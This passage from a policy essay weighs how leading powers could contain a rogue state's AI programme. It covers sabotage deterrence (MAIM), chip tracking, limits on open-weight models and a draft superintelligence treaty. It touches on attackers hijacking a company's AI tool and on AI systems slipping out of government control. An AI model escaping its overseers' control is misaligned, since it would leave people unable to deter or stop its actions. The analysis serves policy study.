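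Containment is therefore more likely to work if the leading powers prepare for it before an accident and the careless state asks for help quickly. A large lead in capability improves the odds, but it doesn't guarantee that the leading powers will prepare or that the careless state will ask for help in time.

### Nuclear command and desperate decisions

In nuclear command, worse AI can be more dangerous than better AI. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He was right, and sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

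A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much such an officer can matter. Suppose an automated system assesses the threat once a day and wrongly reports an attack once in every 10,000 assessments. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false report is about 31%. If an officer recognises nine out of ten false alarms, the chance that one leads to a launch is 3.6%. Without the officer, it is 31%. Removing a person could therefore increase the risk by more than a modest improvement in the software would reduce it.

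North Korea has a motive to remove people from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because it fears that an enemy could kill its leaders in a surprise attack. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law may mean only that officers would follow a plan made in advance, and it does not show that AI could order a launch. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but North Korea was not part of that agreement.

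A lagging state might also start a war because it expected to fall further behind. Bengio mentions authoritarian regimes with nuclear weapons that fear losing the race and would do anything to stay in power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar temptation for the stronger state. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb.

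Japan was the weaker state when it took this risk and attacked the United States in 1941. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer in response to Japanese expansion. Japanese leaders knew that American industry was much larger than theirs, but they also knew that their oil reserves were shrinking, so they attacked Pearl Harbor that December before their position could get worse.

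States need new chips less urgently than new oil, since existing chips keep working for years. Most weak states also avoid attacking much stronger ones. The Soviet Union, for example, did not start a war with the United States when only the United States had nuclear weapons. But if a government believed that its weapons would soon become useless because of a rival's superintelligence, it might consider waiting more dangerous than fighting. Extending the lead would then increase the danger unless the leading powers could convince that government that it would survive.

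### What a state has that criminals lack

Criminals can download the same open-weight models as a state, but a state can support a much longer and larger operation. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times what the Bybit hackers took in 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). North Korea would still struggle to buy chips with the money.

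Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months. They held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI made North Korea's hackers more capable. It does suggest that companies create new openings for attackers when they give AI tools access to their systems. The leading economies use AI most widely, so they may have more of these openings than a lagging state does.

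A state also controls territory. In February 2024 police from several countries seized the servers and website of LockBit, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded payment. They could not seize a government data centre in Pyongyang or Tehran. After the attack on French refrigerators, officials published the names and photographs of three suspects, prosecutors opened a case, and the foreign minister summoned Iran's ambassador, but these steps cannot bring the suspects before a French court while Iran protects them.

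Secrecy helps a state run a large project for years, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Nuclear weapons can protect the project if outsiders discover it. Other governments might hesitate to bomb a North Korean data centre even if they had strong evidence that an AI system there was out of control.

Criminals usually want money, and a catastrophe would hurt their business, while a government at war can want the disruption itself. In 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. The gang said it had wanted only money and soon announced that it was closing.

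### The case that a lagging state adds little

A hostile government with no AI programme would still have its missiles, its scientists could build weapons, and its hackers could download a strong Chinese model. Any model the government trained itself would probably be worse. On this view, the danger comes from open-weight models and the state's existing weapons, and its own programme hardly matters.

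The evidence on cyberattacks mostly supports this. Attackers overheated French refrigerators without advanced AI and, according to Segal, robbed Binance without AI of their own. Criminals everywhere can use the same models, so stopping one state's programme would leave most attackers as capable as before. Governments are also easier to deter than anonymous gangs, because they have cities, armies and leaders that others can threaten.

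The argument is weaker if the state has enough chips to run many agents at once, or if it adapts a downloaded model to military work its developers never intended. The state could also steal a model much stronger than anything available to criminals. And if developers stopped publishing strong models, states with their own programmes would account for more of the remaining danger.

Deterrence also works only if a government controls its AI systems. The threat of retaliation may stop the government from ordering an attack, but it cannot stop an attack by a system the government no longer controls.

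## What could the leading powers do to stop a rogue programme?

The leading powers could slow a rogue programme by keeping it from getting advanced chips, stolen models and new open-weight models, but they probably could not stop it altogether. Their most forceful option is to destroy its data centres, but attacking a state with nuclear weapons could cause a worse catastrophe than the AI programme itself.

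The best-known plan is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It proposes that the United States deter rival powers from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and stay competitive, partly by making more of its chips at home.

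### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can still destroy the other after being attacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that MAIM threatens pre-emption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

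A threatened state would respond in steps, starting by spying on the project. If it did not like what it found, it would secretly spoil training runs, then openly attack the data centres' computers, then strike the buildings or their power supply. Finally, it would widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They expect China to notice such a project and try to stop it, because China would feel threatened whether the Americans controlled the resulting AI or lost control of it. They expect severe tension even if the project failed, because China would treat the attempt as a bid for domination.

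Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks this prediction into three steps. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, but raising each estimate to 80% would double the result to 51%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that a crash programme would be dangerous even if an attack was less likely than not.

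### What the threat needs in order to work

To stop a rogue programme, rivals must first detect it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to spot. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations strengthens Arnold's point, because outsiders watching for enormous training runs would have looked for the wrong thing. Arnold adds that spying on a project can look like an attempt to steal it.

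Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is such a bid, and analysts recognise 90% of the real bids but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce it through inspections and by checking where chips are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise notes that states could improve their ability to see and sabotage each other's projects. But according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the argument is circular if a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections and needs inspections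 to make the threat credible.

The two sides also need a shared understanding of what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without people. MIRI thinks a line there would leave almost no time to react. A developer could also approach it so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Roughly this happened in 2026, when AI took over more and more of the leading laboratories' research while people still directed much of it. There is no public evidence that any government responded with sabotage.

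Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This is a fair point about attacks that everyone recognises as hostile, but training a model is an ordinary business activity, so a developer may not realise that a rival considers it a provocation.

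### Could sabotage stop a large project?

Sabotage would probably delay a large project by months. MIRI points out that developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that the essay's author attended, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI, but none of the attacks halted development.

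Strikes on buildings have a similar limit while factories keep making chips. Suppose a country's stock of AI computing power triples every year. If an attack destroyed half of it, new deliveries would replace the loss in about four and a half months, or seven months if the attack destroyed 90%, provided the country had enough buildings and electricity for the new chips. Attacking the chip supply would do much more lasting damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block that supply for months or years.

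Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND published an early critique of MAIM in 2025. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises its argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might need to disable only the few largest sites, and Harris and Harris heard that a cheap strike could close one for six months or more. Developers could respond by spreading out their sites or moving them underground. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became hard to sabotage in other ways, only the threat of missiles would remain.

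The RAND researchers also ask why a state would give in to the threat. It would lose its programme if it stopped, and lose the same thing if it carried on and was attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that the threat could still push it towards less alarming methods. MIRI argues that to outweigh a prize as large as world domination, the threat would have to include punishment beyond the AI programme. That would bring the two sides closer to war.

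### Would it stay limited?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can deter sabotage as well as carry it out. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack, so China would risk nuclear war by attacking American AI. It might prefer to risk American domination. Nuclear deterrence also depends on facts that both sides understand, such as what a missile launch looks like, and most governments have no similar understanding of AI.

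Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and wants both powers to promise not to attack each other's AI. They would also disperse and protect their data centres and make society harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

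Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is self-defence when used against a state that seeks total power. They also think rivals would be tempted to attack even without a written doctrine, so agreed steps and regular talks can only help. They and Mazarr disagree mainly about how suddenly one state could pull ahead. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, neither power will have much reason to attack. But if one state could pull ahead suddenly, its rival may break a promise not to attack at the first sign that this has happened.

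The two plans conflict in practice. Mazarr would make data centres harder to attack, while supporters of MAIM want them to stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that these supporters should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. But openings left for Chinese spies could also help North Korean hackers steal a model.

### A peer and a small nuclear-armed state

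The table applies the four conditions to China and to a small nuclear-armed state such as North Korea.

| Condition | China | Small nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the project | They can see large data centres but may miss new methods | They could probably find a large cluster but not a few servers |
| Both sides know the trigger | No agreement exists, though fully automated research is a candidate | Fully automated research is a poor trigger, because weaker AI can already do harm |
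| Outsiders can disable the project | They could delay it, but it has many sites and its own chip industry | They could destroy its chips but not every copy of its models |
| The conflict stays limited | This is possible after a cyberattack and doubtful after a missile strike | This is doubtful if the leaders think an invasion has begun |

MAIM suits China better than it suits North Korea. China has a large AI industry to lose and could gain from a deal in which both sides slowed down. It also has spies and hackers who can make its own threats credible. In principle, therefore, the United States and China can each hold back the other.

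Sabotage would do little to stop a rogue programme that runs an adapted open-weight model on a few servers, because if outsiders destroyed them, the state could load the same model onto others. A cluster large enough to train a frontier model would be a much better target, because the state would struggle to replace tens of thousands of smuggled chips. Sabotage could therefore help to keep a rogue state from reaching the frontier.

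Reaching the target could also be difficult. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme about five years earlier, but failed because it could not get into the isolated machines. North Korean AI computers that are connected to the internet would be easier to reach, but the government could disconnect the most important ones.

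A missile strike would be far more dangerous. North Korea's leaders might mistake it for the start of an attack on them, especially if the data centre also served the armed forces. Their 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes makes such a mistake more dangerous. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme.

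Weak states can use sabotage too. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American data centres, because Russia cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country like Russia might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. A doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate self-defence would give such states an excuse for their own sabotage.

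### Keeping advanced AI from spreading

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence works only on actors who weigh costs and benefits, so they rely on nonproliferation to deal with rogue actors. They are thinking mainly of terrorists. Nonproliferation is harder to enforce against a state, which can use diplomats, spies and shipping companies to get what it wants.

The leading powers could track advanced chips from factory to owner, as governments do with the material for nuclear bombs. This is feasible for new chips because very few factories make them. Chips already in use are harder to track. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, notes that owners could avoid new tracking software by never updating their chips. It adds that the danger depends on the total number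 of hidden chips, so it remains even if monitored chips far outnumber them. The leading powers would therefore also have to search for older chips.

Guarding the parameters of unpublished models would stop a rogue programme from stealing them, which is the only direct way for it to reach the frontier. This also needs less foreign cooperation than the other measures, because the leading powers can protect developers on their own territory.

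Limiting open-weight releases would do most to slow a state with few chips, because downloading a model is its quickest way to get one. The limits would only affect new releases, since nobody can recall a model that is already public. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban developers from publishing the parameters of any model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The United States cannot enforce this ban alone, since the best open-weight models are Chinese, and its own testing scheme exempts such models.

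Delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models would be easier to accept than banning it, because developers could still publish them later. If open-weight models trail the leading models by six months and defences take ten months to build, holding back only the dangerous ones for four more months would allow the defences to be ready in time. For models that could help make biological weapons, the delay might have to last years.

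### What nuclear history suggests

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. As Scher and colleagues note, the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually gets some of the credit, although India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it and North Korea built them after leaving.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In the early 1990s, inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. Instead, the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, with technology that came partly from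 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions since then have made the country poorer, but outside experts estimate that it has about 50 warheads.

North Korea thus got its bomb despite inspections, a negotiated freeze and threats of force. The freeze did delay the bomb, since the reactor made no plutonium for about eight years. A similar delay in AI would be very valuable if defenders used it to fix software and prepare for new diseases. It would help little if a single failure could do permanent harm. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence poses that danger, which is why they want stricter rules than those in the nuclear treaty.

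AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons in several ways. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can weigh what a reactor produces to check whether any is missing. When a thief copies a model, the original stays in place, so nothing goes missing. A trillion-parameter model that takes up 500 gigabytes could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in just over an hour. A training run also produces no signal like the tremors from a bomb test, which can be detected thousands of kilometres away.

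Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because they are hard to make and a state needs many of them. But businesses everywhere have legitimate uses for them. And unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the number of chips a state needs falls by a factor of three or six every year as methods improve.

### Washington and Beijing against third parties

Rival powers have worked together on nonproliferation before. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, and South Africa called off the test under pressure from both powers and others. It still built six bombs, which it later dismantled. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid from 1991 to secure and dismantle weapons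 in the former Soviet Union.

China could do more than the United States to restrain North Korea, because it accounts for most of the country's trade and provides many of its internet links. It could pursue chip smugglers and ask its developers to hold back their most dangerous models. The United States could share intelligence and press its allies' companies to do the same. The AI dialogue the two governments began in September 2026 would be an obvious place to start.

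China has reasons to hesitate. American chip controls are aimed at China itself, so Beijing would be helping to enforce a system it wants to weaken. Chinese companies also win customers by publishing their models. And China might tolerate a North Korean AI programme, as it has tolerated a North Korean bomb, rather than risk the collapse of a neighbouring government.

Cooperation can also end when the powers' interests change. Russia voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea for years. But in March 2024, while it was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and China abstained.

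### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft goes much further than joint pressure on North Korea, because it would also stop the United States and China from advancing. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so they want to include every country.

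The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, which would affect states that adapt open-weight models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to carry out 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not do much. But if the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 68 days. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, this would take 51 days after two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or more efficient to train.

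A research ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues hope it can be done because the research depends on so few people, with perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and only hundreds who are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and be stationed in high-risk organisations. Countries could offer whistleblowers money and asylum, which might be one of the few ways to learn about a programme in a closed state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in training a model across scattered sites would make checking much harder.

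Countries that refused to join would get no advanced chips or chip-making equipment. If one of them worked towards superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. The draft would turn MAIM's threat into an agreed rule with an earlier trigger. MIRI's essay on MAIM recommends the same change, because inspectors can find a large group of chips more easily than they can judge how close a model is to superintelligence.

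Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up America's lead, impose large costs on industry and delay useful AI, and that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures. These would be worth having even without the full treaty, because better information about chips would also help to find a rogue programme.

### Who would restrain the enforcers?

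The draft gives most of the power to an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, and the council can act only when both agree. The two could therefore use the organisation together against anyone else, but not against each other. Other countries may join the council's discussions only if the two invite them.

The draft also treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This rule stops a government from excusing such work as peaceful research. It also means that a country could face sanctions, or worse, over a large medical model it had failed to register. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, partly to avoid such unnecessary action, but the states with the most power over the process would also have the strongest armies.

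The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how badly enforcement can go wrong. The United States and its allies said Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. United Nations inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and wanted more time. The invaders found no stockpiles, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. Evidence about AI would often be weaker, because the same data centre can train a weapon-design model one month and run a shopping website the next.

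Enforcers may also fail to keep their side of a bargain. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, but the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads each. States without the bomb have complained about this for decades. An AI agreement would face the same complaint from the start if Washington and Beijing kept building stronger systems while forbidding others to do so. Some governments would then see a secret programme as their only protection.

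Several changes would make abuse harder. Inspectors could report to all members instead of only two, and the rules could require the council to publish its evidence before anyone used force. Countries that accept the limits could receive guaranteed access to safe AI and a promise that nobody will use AI to overthrow their governments. A superpower could still act alone, but it would face greater consequences for doing so, and a government that feared the leading powers would have a better reason to let inspectors in.
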